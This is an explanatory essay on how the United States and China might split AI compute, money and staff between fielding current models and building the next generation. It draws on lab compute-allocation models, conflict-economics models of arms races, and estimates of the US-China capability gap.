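# Racing states choosing between fielding current AI and building the next generation

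## What are the racing states choosing between?

States that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) have limited chips, money and skilled people, and must divide them between using the AI they already have and developing better AI. Suppose a government controls 100,000 AI chips. It can use some of them to run today's models, which pick targets for the air force, sift intercepted messages for the intelligence agencies and write code for the country's firms. It can use the rest to train the next model, which should do all of this better but is of no use until its training ends. Any chip that runs models for the air force this month is unavailable for training during that time.

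*Fielding* means putting existing AI models to work in the armed forces, intelligence, government or the economy. *Building* means devoting compute, money and people to the next, stronger generation of models. *Compute* is the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI. Building includes running models to help with AI research as well as training them. For example, when developers use a model to write training code, that counts as building, even though nobody is training that model at the time.

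### Where the chips go

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single lab with three uses for its compute. The lab can serve customers, which is fielding. It can do capability research, which is building: training stronger models and testing better methods. Or it can do safety research, work that makes present and later models less likely to cause harm. If *i*, *x* and *s* are the shares of compute that go to customers, capability research and safety research, then

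*x* + *s* + *i* = 1,

and a point added to one share has to come out of another. Gan's starting example gives 50 percent to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

The equation holds because a chip does a fixed number of calculations per second, and a calculation done for a customer is not available to a researcher. But a lab can move chips from one use to another. Gan quotes the US lab Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, customers and internal use. In the same company filing, Anthropic warns that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, as could happen with a data center designed for training once the training is over. A government that can move its chips between uses can respond within days when a rival fields AI, while one whose data centers suit only training has to buy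 new ones first.

Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes safety research and internal use as well as capability research, so it somewhat overstates the share spent on building the next generation. Even so, the lab spent far more on its future models than on serving its current ones.

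### What fielding yields now and building yields later

Fielding current AI brings immediate benefits. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon targeting system that ran on Anthropic's Claude and Palantir software. In February 2026, it helped US planners select over 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. In testing, a Maven cell of 20 people had matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000-person cell that the United States used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. More routine uses help too. The US Army has software that predicts which equipment will fail, so commanders can move spare parts in advance. The Maven figures measure speed and labor saved, not how much closer the faster targeting brought the United States to its aims in the war.

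Späth also reports that Maven used roughly 20 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day at its peak, about as many as 80,000 heavy civilian users. That is a small load for a commercial model with millions of customers. If the figure is right, choosing targets for a large air campaign takes few chips away from training, and most of the fielding that competes with building the next generation for data centers is civilian. Ukraine's self-steering drones also take little computing power from training, because they carry their own small computers, which nobody would use to train a large model. Military fielding still uses money and engineers, and it may need more compute in the future.

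A state that builds the next generation of AI gains nothing now but may gain a great deal later, because on some tasks it cannot make up for a weaker model by running more copies of it. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American governments' AI testing institutes asked models to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most capable US models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released that month, did so in none. Running more copies of Kimi K3 would not obviously have closed that gap.

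Cutting the compute for capability research delays the next model, but the pace of research probably falls less than proportionally. In Gan's scenario, the pace rises with the square root of compute. Halving the chips for capability research then cuts the pace to about 71 percent, so work that would have taken 12 months takes about 17 rather than 24. But better models speed up research, so a state that slows its building also delays the tools that would have made building faster. In the same scenario, the final model does research ten times as fast as the first one on the same compute.

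### Two analogies from economics

One old way economists think about such a division is *guns versus butter*, the choice between spending a nation's resources on arms and spending them on welfare. President Eisenhower said in 1953 that one heavy bomber cost as much as a modern brick school in each of more than 30 cities. How many guns a government wants depends partly on how many its rival has. If no war comes, the government could have spent the money better on schools, unless the guns deterred the war.

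*Consumption versus investment* is the choice between using resources now and investing them for later, as when a farmer decides whether to eat grain or sow it. Gan makes this comparison directly, giving customers in the model of the lab the same role as consumption in models of economic growth.

A state has to decide both what its AI is for and when it should bring benefits. The guns-and-butter analogy is about the first decision and the other analogy is about the second, so fielding and building don't correspond to guns and butter in either order.

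| | Security ("guns") | Welfare ("butter") |
|---|---|---|
| **Now: fielding** | Target selection, intelligence analysis, cyber defense | Software, medicine, public services |
| **Later: building** | Stronger weapons and cyberattacks from the next model | Faster growth and better medicine from the next model |

At any given moment, fielded chips are doing either military or civilian work, but a training run can serve both purposes because the developer does not have to decide beforehand what the finished model will do. Claude, for example, helped to choose targets in Iran, and firms use it to write commercial software. The next generation is therefore both an investment and a future weapon, and a rival cannot tell from the size of a large training run which of these to prepare for.

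Fielding current AI can also help build the next generation. Customers' fees from some civilian uses help pay for the next generation of chips, while military use brings experience but seldom revenue.

### The choice as a two-player game

The discussion so far has mostly left out the rival. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can include it. In this example, two states, A and B, each put most of their resources into either building or fielding. Each cell below lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

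| | B mostly builds | B mostly fields |
|---|---|---|
| **A mostly builds** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A mostly fields** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both states build the next generation, both get stronger models and neither faces much of a threat in the meantime. If only one fields its current AI, it gains an immediate advantage and leaves the other worse off. If both field, the advantages cancel out and both get the next generation later.

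A state's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what its rival does. If B builds, A gets 4 from fielding and 3 from building. If B fields, A gets 2 from fielding and 1 from building. Fielding is therefore A's best response in both cases, and B's too, because the table is symmetrical. An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither state gains by changing course alone. The only equilibrium here is for both to field, which gives each state 2, although both would prefer the 3 each would get if both built. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but who would both get lighter sentences if both kept quiet.

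The payoffs for AI need not come in this order. Suppose that fielding alone is worth only 2, because the next generation will soon make today's advantage worthless. Each state then does best by matching its rival, so there are two equilibria, one in which both build and one in which both field. Which one they end up in depends on what each expects of the other. Or suppose that the original table changes only in that a state that keeps building while its rival fields gets 3 instead of 1, because it suffers little harm before its better model is ready. The best response to a rival's fielding is then to build, and in equilibrium one state fields while the other builds.

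*Matching* means moving resources from building to fielding because the rival has fielded more. In the table, A should match if the 2 it gets from fielding in the right-hand column is larger than the number above it. Much of the disagreement about AI races is about that number. The table simplifies a good deal. Real states divide their resources between building and fielding, choose again every year, and see only part of what the other side is doing. A dilemma can also run in the opposite direction, when two states would both rather use their chips for welfare today but build because each fears the other's next model.

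### The two states and the gap between them

The two states are the United States and China. Späth argues that the race between them goes to whoever is first, while other countries can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building their own frontier models. Späth also judges that no other country can realistically secure independent access to everything AI depends on, from chips to talent.

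Private labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do most of the building in the United States, and the government does not own most of the chips, so the country does not choose as a single player. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier labs in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Chinese labs are companies too, though several receive support from state investment funds and subsidized compute. Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were more interested in spreading AI through the economy than in reaching artificial general intelligence. Either government can use contracts,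 subsidies and rules to push its companies toward fielding current AI or building the next generation, but how a company divides its resources between the two depends at least as much on its profits and investors.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is usually measured by how many months ago an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does now. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI (2026), the American testing institute, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring. It found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was similar overall to an American model from December 2025 and, on cyber tasks, to one from February 2026, which makes the gaps six and four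 months. UK AISI (2026), the British institute, put GLM-5.2 four months behind on narrow cyber tasks and seven on longer ones, where it had measured gaps of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run).

Kimi K3, released in July, took first place in a test of front-end coding, ahead of the best public American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited this result, but its headline went too far. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 had entered one general ranking of models in third place, but by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), it had fallen to ninth.

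Comparisons that use test scores instead of months make the gap look misleadingly small. The AI Index puts it at 2.7 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) at around 3 percent. In Epoch AI's own scores, DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, got 144.6, about 5 percent less than the 152.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of the same month. But OpenAI's o3 had already scored 146.8 in April, so that 5 percent difference represented more than seven months of work.

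In September, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that Western experts generally put the American lead at around six months. In the newest official statement, on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. Its main evidence is an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is close to the experts' estimate, so the larger change is that Z.ai's model is open-weight and anyone with a few thousand dollars of compute can strip out its safeguards.

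A week later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could instead widen to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. That is a forecast, whereas the committee was describing existing models. The best estimate for late 2026 is that Chinese models are about six months behind overall and four or five months behind in cyber. For a state deciding how much to build, the gap is also a rough guide to how long a lead lasts, since a Chinese lab can probably do by July what an American lab can do in January.

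## What do guns-versus-butter models say about two rivals?

The game between states A and B used invented payoffs. Economists who study conflict derive such payoffs from how much each side can spend and how much its arms can win. Their models are mostly about armies, and the alternative to arms is ordinary consumption rather than a stronger generation of AI. But the models show how two rivals can both arm heavily and end up poorer as a result.

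### The basic contest

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out the standard version. Two states each have resources worth *R*. Each turns part of them into arms and the rest into output, the "butter" that its people consume. No court or police force protects either state's output, so everything the two produce goes into one pool, and their arms decide who gets how much of it. A *contest function* is a formula that turns two sides' efforts into each side's share of a prize or chance of winning it. In the simplest one, if A has *a* arms and B has *b*,

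A's share = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If A has 60 arms and its rival has 40, A gets 60 percent of the pool. The 60 percent can also represent A's chance of winning a war and taking the whole pool, which is worth the same to a state that is indifferent to risk.

The pool contains whatever the two states have not spent on arms, 2*R* − *a* − *b*. A's payoff is its share of that:

*a* / (*a* + *b*) × (2*R* − *a* − *b*) = 2*R* × *a* / (*a* + *b*) − *a*.

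One more small unit of arms raises the first term on the right at a rate of 2*R* × *b* / (*a* + *b*)² and costs A one unit. A should keep arming until the gain has fallen to the cost, which happens when (*a* + *b*)² = 2*Rb*. A's best response is therefore

*a* = √(2*Rb*) − *b*.

B faces the same problem, so in equilibrium both choose the same amount, *g*. Putting *g* in place of *a* and *b* gives 4*g*² = 2*Rg*, or

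*g* = *R*/2.

Each state has resources *R* and spends half of them on arms. What the two states have left forms a pool worth *R*, and each takes half of it, *R*/2. If both disarmed, the pool would be worth 2*R*, and an equal split would give each state *R*.

Mutual disarmament is not an equilibrium, because a state with even a few arms could take almost everything from an unarmed rival. The table shows A's best response to different amounts of its rival's arms when *R* is 100.

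| B's arms | A's best response | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 162 |
| 18 | 42 | 98 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 72 | 48 | 32 |
| 98 | 42 | 18 |

A arms far more heavily than a weak B but cuts back against a very strong B, because each extra unit then changes A's share by less. Near the equilibrium, A hardly reacts to B. If B goes from 50 to 60, A's best response falls from 50 to about 49.5. Both states arm heavily here because the prize is large, not because they copy each other's increases.

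The two states also arm more when an advantage in arms is more decisive. A more general contest function, *a*ᵐ / (*a*ᵐ + *b*ᵐ), represents this decisiveness with the exponent *m*. Each state then puts *mR*/(*m* + 1) into arms and ends with *R*/(*m* + 1). When *m* is one half, for example, each puts a third of its resources into arms and ends with two thirds. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, suggests that *m* was higher for the big armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for medieval levies. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate a contest function from data, so any value of *m* for forces that use AI is a guess.

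The basic model also assumes that arms decide who gets everything the two states produce, which greatly overstates what the United States and China could take from each other. If arms decide who gets only a fraction *σ* of output, and each state keeps the rest of its own, the same steps give arms spending of *g* = *σR*/2 for each state, where *R* is its resources. With a tenth of output at stake, each state spends only 5 percent of its resources on arms.

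Being richer gives a state little advantage in this contest. Suppose A has 140 and B has 60. Each still spends 50 on arms, half of the average endowment, and each ends up with 50. B has spent five sixths of its resources on arms, while A has spent just over a third. Hirshleifer, one of the founders of this field, called this the *paradox of power*. The poorer side has less to lose by giving up production, so it puts a larger share of its resources into arms. The result weakens if the two states' outputs complement each other or if the states dislike risk, because more resources then do bring more power. It is still a reason not to predict the outcome of a race from the two sides' budgets.

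Being better at producing butter can even hurt a state. If A gets four times as much output as B from the same resources, A gives up more output for each weapon, so it builds half as many as B and gets only a third of the pool. Skaperdas describes work by Gonzalez in which a state does best to refuse a superior technology, even a free one. That conclusion depends on the technology improving butter but not guns, whereas a better AI model usually improves both.

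### When rivals can leave each other alone

In the basic contest, the states divide the pool once and cannot choose to leave each other's output alone. Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993) gives them that choice. Two states repeatedly decide whether to attack and how to split their resources between arms and the things they value for their own sake. They take turns, so each chooses its arms knowing that the other can respond in the next period. Arms do not accumulate from one period to the next. Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) compares the decision to choosing how many soldiers to employ each year.

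Peace lasts if each state gains at least as much from keeping the current level of arms as it would from arming further and attacking. This condition fails when states have too few arms, because a rival could arm further and win. It also fails when they have too many, because a state that spends heavily on deterrence every year may prefer to fight once and end that spending.

Suppose each state has an income of 100 a year and has to spend 15 of it to deter an attack. A war would permanently destroy 20 percent of their combined income of 200, and the winner would take the remaining 160 and need no more arms. At even odds, war is worth 80 a year to each state and peace is worth 85, so neither attacks. If war destroyed only 10 percent, it would be worth 90, and both would rather fight than go on paying for deterrence. (The example leaves out the cost of the war year itself.)

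When peace is possible, a range of arms levels can usually keep it. Powell proves that one peaceful outcome is better for both states than all the others, and Fearon describes it as the one with the least arms. The military burden in that outcome is just enough to make a breakout unprofitable. It is heavier when conquest is worth more or attackers have a bigger advantage, and lighter when war does more damage.

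This result depends heavily on the states taking turns. In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007), both states choose their arms at the same time, and lasting peace is impossible except when war is extremely costly or in a few special cases. If both states held equal arms and never fought, either could save money by trimming its forces slightly, since the other's small advantage would not make a costly war worth starting. Both would then keep trimming until one did better by arming heavily and attacking. In equilibrium, each state varies its arms unpredictably among low levels that leave it open to attack, high levels that make it worth attacking the other, and middle levels that deter attack. War eventually comes if one state can still change part of its arms while the other is responding.

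AI looks like such a case, because a government that controls its chips may be able to move them from training to military use within days. But the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so an all-out war between them would be extremely destructive. Jackson and Morelli's result is more worrying for cyberattacks and other conflicts that both sides expect to survive.

### When arms accumulate

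In Fearon's own model, arms accumulate over time. In each period, both states choose whether to build one more unit, see what the other has done, and decide whether to attack. An attacker with at least *r* times as many arms as the defender is certain to win, and an attacker with fewer loses everything. Here *r* is an *overmatch threshold*, the ratio of fielded strength beyond which the stronger side can coerce or disarm the weaker.

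If conquest is worth the cost of building and both states are patient, they build until neither could reach the threshold by adding one unit while the other added none. With *a* units each, that requires (*a* + 1)/*a* to be less than *r*, so they stop at the smallest whole number above 1/(*r* − 1). If *r* is 3, meaning an attacker needs three times the defender's arms, they stop at one unit each. They stop at three units each if *r* is 1.5, and at 11 if it is 1.1.

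A "unit" in this model is whatever a state can add before its rival notices and reacts. Secret or sudden build-ups make the units larger, so both states need more arms to be safe. This may apply to fielded AI more than to warships, because a rival can watch a shipyard by satellite but cannot easily see which model a military network is running.

When the two states are alike, a state endangers itself by failing to keep up, not by racing. But the prospect of a long race can be dangerous, because both states prefer to fight at the start if reaching a stable level of arms would cost too much. An advantage for attackers raises that level, which makes an early war more likely. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, disputes the general rule that such an advantage is bad, arguing that increasing it leads to better outcomes under some conditions. Jackson and Morelli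 also found fewer wars when extra arms did more to decide who wins, because more states then armed enough to deter each other, though their higher spending could cancel the benefit.

Fearon also models a race between a state that wants territory and one that only wants to keep its own. The defensive state usually ends up with more arms, because it has an attack to deter and its rival doesn't. Neither can be sure what the other will do, and war breaks out if the aggressive state happens to build while the defensive one holds off. In Fearon's five numerical examples, war broke out in about 0.2 to 1.5 percent of races.

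Many earlier writers treated an arms race between two states as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each state can punish cheating by going back to arming, so a promise to disarm can hold. Fearon objects that a state that loses a war may not be around to punish anybody. No level of arms below the lowest stable one is then an equilibrium, and talks cannot make it one. The historical record fits this objection fairly well, since lasting disarmed peace is rare even though states deal with each other repeatedly (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023, *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work*).

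In Fearon (2018), *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, arms influence how two states settle their disputes without a war, as well as whether one can conquer the other. The states can cooperate by limiting their arms, but only as far as the risk of attack allows. This model fits the United States and China better than one in which arms serve only for conquest, because both have nuclear weapons and an advantage in AI would mostly be useful to them as leverage.

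### Better weapons or more of them

These models all treat every unit of arms as equally good. *Quality versus quantity in arms races* (Hirao, 1994) instead separates the quality of a country's weapons from their number, which makes it the closest classical model to the choice between building the next generation of AI and fielding the current one.

In Hirao's model, each country's military chooses the quality of its weapons, and its government then decides how many to buy. In the stronger country, higher quality discourages the rival from buying weapons, but it also leads the country's own government to buy fewer, which the military doesn't want. When the stakes of the conflict are high, the effect on the rival outweighs the effect at home, so the stronger side commits to better weapons than it would if it chose quality and quantity together. Overall, Hirao finds a bias toward quality in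 countries with more efficient defense technology, especially if they can expand production cheaply.

Hirao thinks this fits the Cold War, when the United States preferred advanced weapons and the Soviet Union had more conventional ones. Other explanations fit too, including a procurement system that gave American suppliers little reason to keep costs down.

In AI, private labs choose the quality of the models, and governments decide how widely to use them in their armed forces. A lab with a lead might discourage a rival from fielding weaker systems by announcing a much stronger one. But labs, unlike the militaries in Hirao's model, don't necessarily want their government to buy more arms. The model also has only one period, so better quality takes money but no time. It therefore leaves out the main danger for a state deciding whether to build the next generation of AI, which is having to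 get by with its old weapons while it waits for better ones.

### Israel and Syria

In *Short-term versus long-term military planning*, Bar-El, Kagan and Tishler (2009) used a guns-versus-butter model to calculate what Israel and Syria should each buy over eight five-year periods, based on real figures for government budgets, growth rates and weapon prices. Both countries could buy conventional weapons. Syria could also buy relatively cheap weapons of mass destruction, and Israel could also buy expensive modern systems to counter Syria's weapons. Each government valued civilian services and its security, which depended on its own weapons and its rival's.

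The researchers also let each government choose between planning for the whole future at the start and planning one period at a time, which ignores the later benefits of weapons that last for decades. The table gives the total value to each country over the first 25 years, with Israel's number first.

| | Syria plans one period at a time | Syria plans ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Israel plans one period at a time** | 37.5, 10.3 | 28.7, 11.2 |
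| **Israel plans ahead** | 43.1, 6.9 | 31.1, 7.9 |

A government that plans ahead counts the future benefits of its weapons, so it buys more of them. When both countries do this, much of the extra security cancels out, and the money is no longer available for schools and hospitals. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because planning ahead is each one's best response whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither planned ahead.

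The dilemma persisted when the researchers varied their assumptions over a wide range. However, they did not test the model's predictions against what Israel and Syria later bought. The results also depend on assumptions about how much each government valued security, which cannot be read directly from any budget. The study shows that plausible figures can produce a prisoner's dilemma, but it does not establish that the two countries were in one.

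Bar-El and colleagues also argue that an army does better to spend on research and equipment in quiet times and switch to training and readiness when war is close. They recommend "spiral development", in which an army fields the parts of a system that already work and adds improved parts as they mature. This method suits AI better than submarines, because a developer can replace a model without replacing the computers it runs on.

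### From arms to AI

The basic contest applies to AI wherever a system's value depends on the rival's system being worse, as in targeting and cyberattack. It mostly doesn't apply to medical research, because a drug that an American model helps discover cures just as many Americans if China has discovered one too.

In the basic model, arms produce nothing. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, call a contest "pure conflict" when the two sides' efforts benefit no one else. They contrast this with employees competing for a promotion, whose extra work also benefits the company. Much fielded AI is closer to the promotion contest. For example, a model that finds software flaws can be used to protect a country's own banks as well as to attack its rival's.

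It is easy to add this to the basic contest. Let each unit of arms also produce a fraction *α* of the output that it would have produced in civilian use. The net cost of a unit falls from 1 to 1 − *α*, and the equilibrium becomes

*g* = *R* / (2(1 − *α*)),

up to a maximum of *R*. When *α* is a quarter, each state puts two thirds of its resources into arms instead of half. Its payoff is still *R*/2, because the lower cost of each unit leads both states to buy more until the saving is gone. Only when *α* is above one half, so that both have put everything into dual-use arms and can add no more, does each end up with more than *R*/2. At 0.8, each gets 0.8*R*. Civilian benefits from fielded AI therefore make a race to field more intense, and they have to be large before the two states come out ahead.

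Fielding AI is closer to Powell's yearly bill for soldiers than to Fearon's growing stockpile, because fielded AI uses chips and electricity every day and a model can fall behind the frontier within months. Research knowledge, data centers and experienced staff are most of what accumulates in AI, and building the next generation adds more of these than fielding does. Bar-El and colleagues found their dilemma more likely when weapons depreciate slowly. By that reasoning, two governments that look far ahead are more likely to overspend on building than on fielding.

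Most of these models also hold technology fixed, but there are exceptions. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022), in *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade*, let two countries choose between consuming now and investing in their future productive and military capacities. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* uses another guns-versus-butter model, with a technology leader and a laggard, to examine when a technology transfer between them is desirable and feasible. Koubi modeled military research itself as a race. But in the basic contest, a state that buys fewer guns gets only more butter, whereas a state that fields less AI can get a stronger model next year. Including that trade-off requires at least two periods, one for the systems the states field now and one for those they are building.

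## How should one state divide its effort between fielding and building?

The simplest model with two periods leaves the rival out. One state puts a share *f* of its compute, money and people into fielding the AI it has, and the remaining 1 − *f* into building the next generation. Its payoff is

ln *f* + *W* ln(1 − *f*).

The first term is what the state gets now from fielding, and the second is what it gets later from building. *W* is the *future weight*, the discounted value of the later contest divided by the value of the present one. A state with a *W* of 3 has three times as much at stake later as now. The logarithm, ln, represents diminishing returns, so raising effort from 10 to 20 percent adds as much as raising it from 20 to 40.

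Moving a little from building to fielding raises the first term at a rate of 1/*f* and lowers the second at a rate of *W*/(1 − *f*). The state should keep moving resources until the two rates are equal, which happens when

*f* = 1/(1 + *W*).

The best fielding share is 50 percent when *W* is 1, 25 percent when *W* is 3, and 10 percent when *W* is 9. These figures, like the other worked numbers below, are illustrations, because nobody can look up *W* for the United States or China.

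The best split does not depend on the state's total budget. A state with twice as many chips gets more from both uses but should divide them in the same proportions. If returns did not diminish, and the last chip in each use were worth as much as the first, the state should put everything into building when *W* is above 1 and everything into fielding when *W* is below 1.

Small errors in the split do little harm. If *W* is 3, the best split puts 25 percent of resources into fielding. Putting in 35 percent instead is as bad as losing about 2 percent of all resources and splitting the rest perfectly. A state that wrongly thought *W* was 1 would put in 50 percent, which is as bad as losing 12 percent.

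### What raises and lowers the future weight

Suppose the next generation takes 12 months to build and the state then benefits from it for 36 months. If every month counts equally, *W* is 36/12, or 3. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | *W* | Best fielding share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 25% |
| An impatient state values the later months half as much | 1.5 | 40% |
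| The next generation arrives in 6 months | 6 | 14% |
| A threat of war makes each month before it arrives worth three times as much | 1 | 50% |

Fast progress raises *W* because today's AI has less time to be useful before something better replaces it. Fast progress also makes the replacement better. In Gan's scenario, a given amount of compute provides ten times as much service to customers at the end of an 18-month period as at the start. Customers value the larger amount only about three times as highly, because Gan assumes that the value of services rises with the square root of their quantity.

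But fast progress also shortens the life of the next generation. If it arrives in six months and stays useful for only 18 months, *W* is still 3. Fast progress therefore raises *W* mainly when work on the next generation also helps with later ones. It probably does help, since a lab keeps its methods, staff and data centers from one model to the next.

There is good evidence that models go out of date quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, writes that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. Epoch AI expects smaller, cheaper models to match today's frontier soon. A state that fields a frontier model at great expense this year may be able to field an equally good one cheaply next year. But soldiers who have learned to work with AI, and the data links that feed it, are still useful after a developer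 swaps in a better model.

A near-term threat of war lowers *W* because it makes the months before the next model arrives more valuable, as in the last row of the table, and reduces the chance that the state will ever use that model. If the state has a one-in-three chance of losing the war before it can use the model, *W* in that row falls from 1 to two thirds, and the best fielding share rises to 60 percent.

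### How much a smaller building share delays the next model

The formula for *f* doesn't include how long the next model takes. Gan's law of capability growth does:

pace of progress = *φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)ⁿ.

Here *F* is the capability of the best model so far, *K* is all the lab's compute, and *x* is the share of that compute used for capability research. *φ*(*F*) is research productivity, or how much a model of capability *F* helps with research. The exponent *n* measures how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets *n* to one half, so the pace rises with the square root of compute.

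Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers how long a lab would need to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With half its compute in capability research, the lab would need 18 months, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan calculates that cutting that share to 25 percent would lengthen the time to 22.1 months.

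Halving the research compute would double the time from 18 to 36 months if the pace were proportional to compute and the lab never got any more chips. If the pace is instead proportional to the square root of compute, the time falls to 25.5 months, still without new chips. Growth in compute accounts for the rest of the reduction. Gan assumes that the lab's compute doubles every six months, so the slower lab reaches each stage later but with more chips.

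Research capacity, (*xK*)ⁿ, grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every 12 months when compute doubles every six. The total capacity that a lab has used by month *T* is then proportional to 2^(*T*/12) − 1, which is 1.83 at month 18. A lab with half the research share uses capacity at 71 percent of that rate, so it has to continue until 2^(*T*/12) − 1 reaches 1.83 × √2, or 2.59, at month 22.1. Research productivity drops out of the calculation because a model of a given capability helps both labs equally.

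The same steps give the end date for smaller shares.

| Share of compute in capability research | End of the period |
|---|---|
| 50% | month 18 |
| 25% | month 22.1 |
| 12.5% | month 26.6 |
| 5% | month 33.1 |

Each percentage point of compute taken from development delays its end by more than the last. Giving up one point causes a delay of 0.11 months, or about three days, when development has a 50 percent share, and about a week when it has 25 percent. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows that a lab starting a year late can repeat the same development with one eighth of its compute instead of one half, because its compute has quadrupled in the meantime, though it still reaches every stage a year late.

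A four-month delay can be a large setback because progress in the scenario speeds up so much that half of the capability gains come in the last three months. By Gan's formulas, when the full-speed lab finishes in month 18, the lab that halved its research share has made only 44 percent of the gains, a level the full-speed lab reached in the middle of month 15. Four months is also most of the lead for a state whose rival is about six months behind.

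These figures describe a scenario, and Gan did not estimate the exponent from data. The delay is not very sensitive to the exponent, however. The lab with the smaller share finishes in month 20.9 if *n* is 0.3 and in month 23.4 if *n* is 1. The assumed growth in compute is fast for a whole country. It matches the growth in Anthropic's compute spending, which quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, but *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds slower growth in the computing power of all AI chips sold. With a nine-month doubling time, the lab would finish in month 22.9. A larger uncertainty is whether research will keep speeding up as the scenario assumes.

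Gan's law also affects the best split. If the later contest depends on the pace of research, and that pace rises with the square root of compute, then the best fielding share is 1/(1 + *W*/2), which is 40 percent when *W* is 3. But the benefits of fielding may also rise with the square root of compute, in which case the best share is 25 percent again.

### When fielding helps building

Fielding chips can also help research, which the calculations so far leave out. It earns revenue that can pay for more chips, and it produces data on where models fail. Developers also improve their products by selling them, and some of those products, such as coding agents, are useful to researchers.

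Suppose that a fraction *c* of each fielded unit returns as research input. Research then gets (1 − *f*) + *cf* instead of 1 − *f*, and the best fielding share becomes

*f* = 1/((1 − *c*)(1 + *W*)),

up to a maximum of 1. For a state with a *W* of 3, this gives:

| Fraction returned to research (*c*) | Best fielding share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 or more | 100% |

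When *c* is 0.5, the best fielding share doubles from 25 to 50 percent. The state puts the other 50 percent directly into building and gets another 25 percent back from fielding, so building still receives the 75 percent it would get if fielding returned nothing. When *c* is above 0.75, the state should field everything and do its research with the returns. A return that takes a year to arrive should count for less, because it comes too late to help the next model.

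So the answer depends heavily on *c*, which nobody reports directly. The closest thing to evidence is how labs use their compute and what they earn from it.

### How labs divide their compute

Gan's figure of at least 73 percent comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company's first public sale of shares. By Gan's reading, paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest includes spending on free users, which counts as fielding, so the share spent on building may have been lower than 73 percent.

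According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI has also broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai. Voronoi, a chart site, gives those figures in dollars, and the shares below are calculated from them.

| Lab and period | Share of compute for research and development | Source |
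|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75% | Gan |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | Voronoi |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 73%, counting free users and internal use | Gan |
| MiniMax, 2025 | about 78% | Voronoi |
| Z.ai, 2025 | about 95% | Voronoi |

Most of this research compute goes to experiments and other work rather than to training the final version of a model. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research spending at all three companies it examined. A lab can therefore shift compute toward customers gradually by running fewer experiments, without abandoning a half-finished model.

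We cannot infer *c* from the splits, because different combinations of *c* and *W* lead to the same choice. OpenAI's even split would be best for a lab with a *W* of 1 whose fielding contributes nothing to its research, but also for a lab with a *W* of 3 and a *c* of 0.5.

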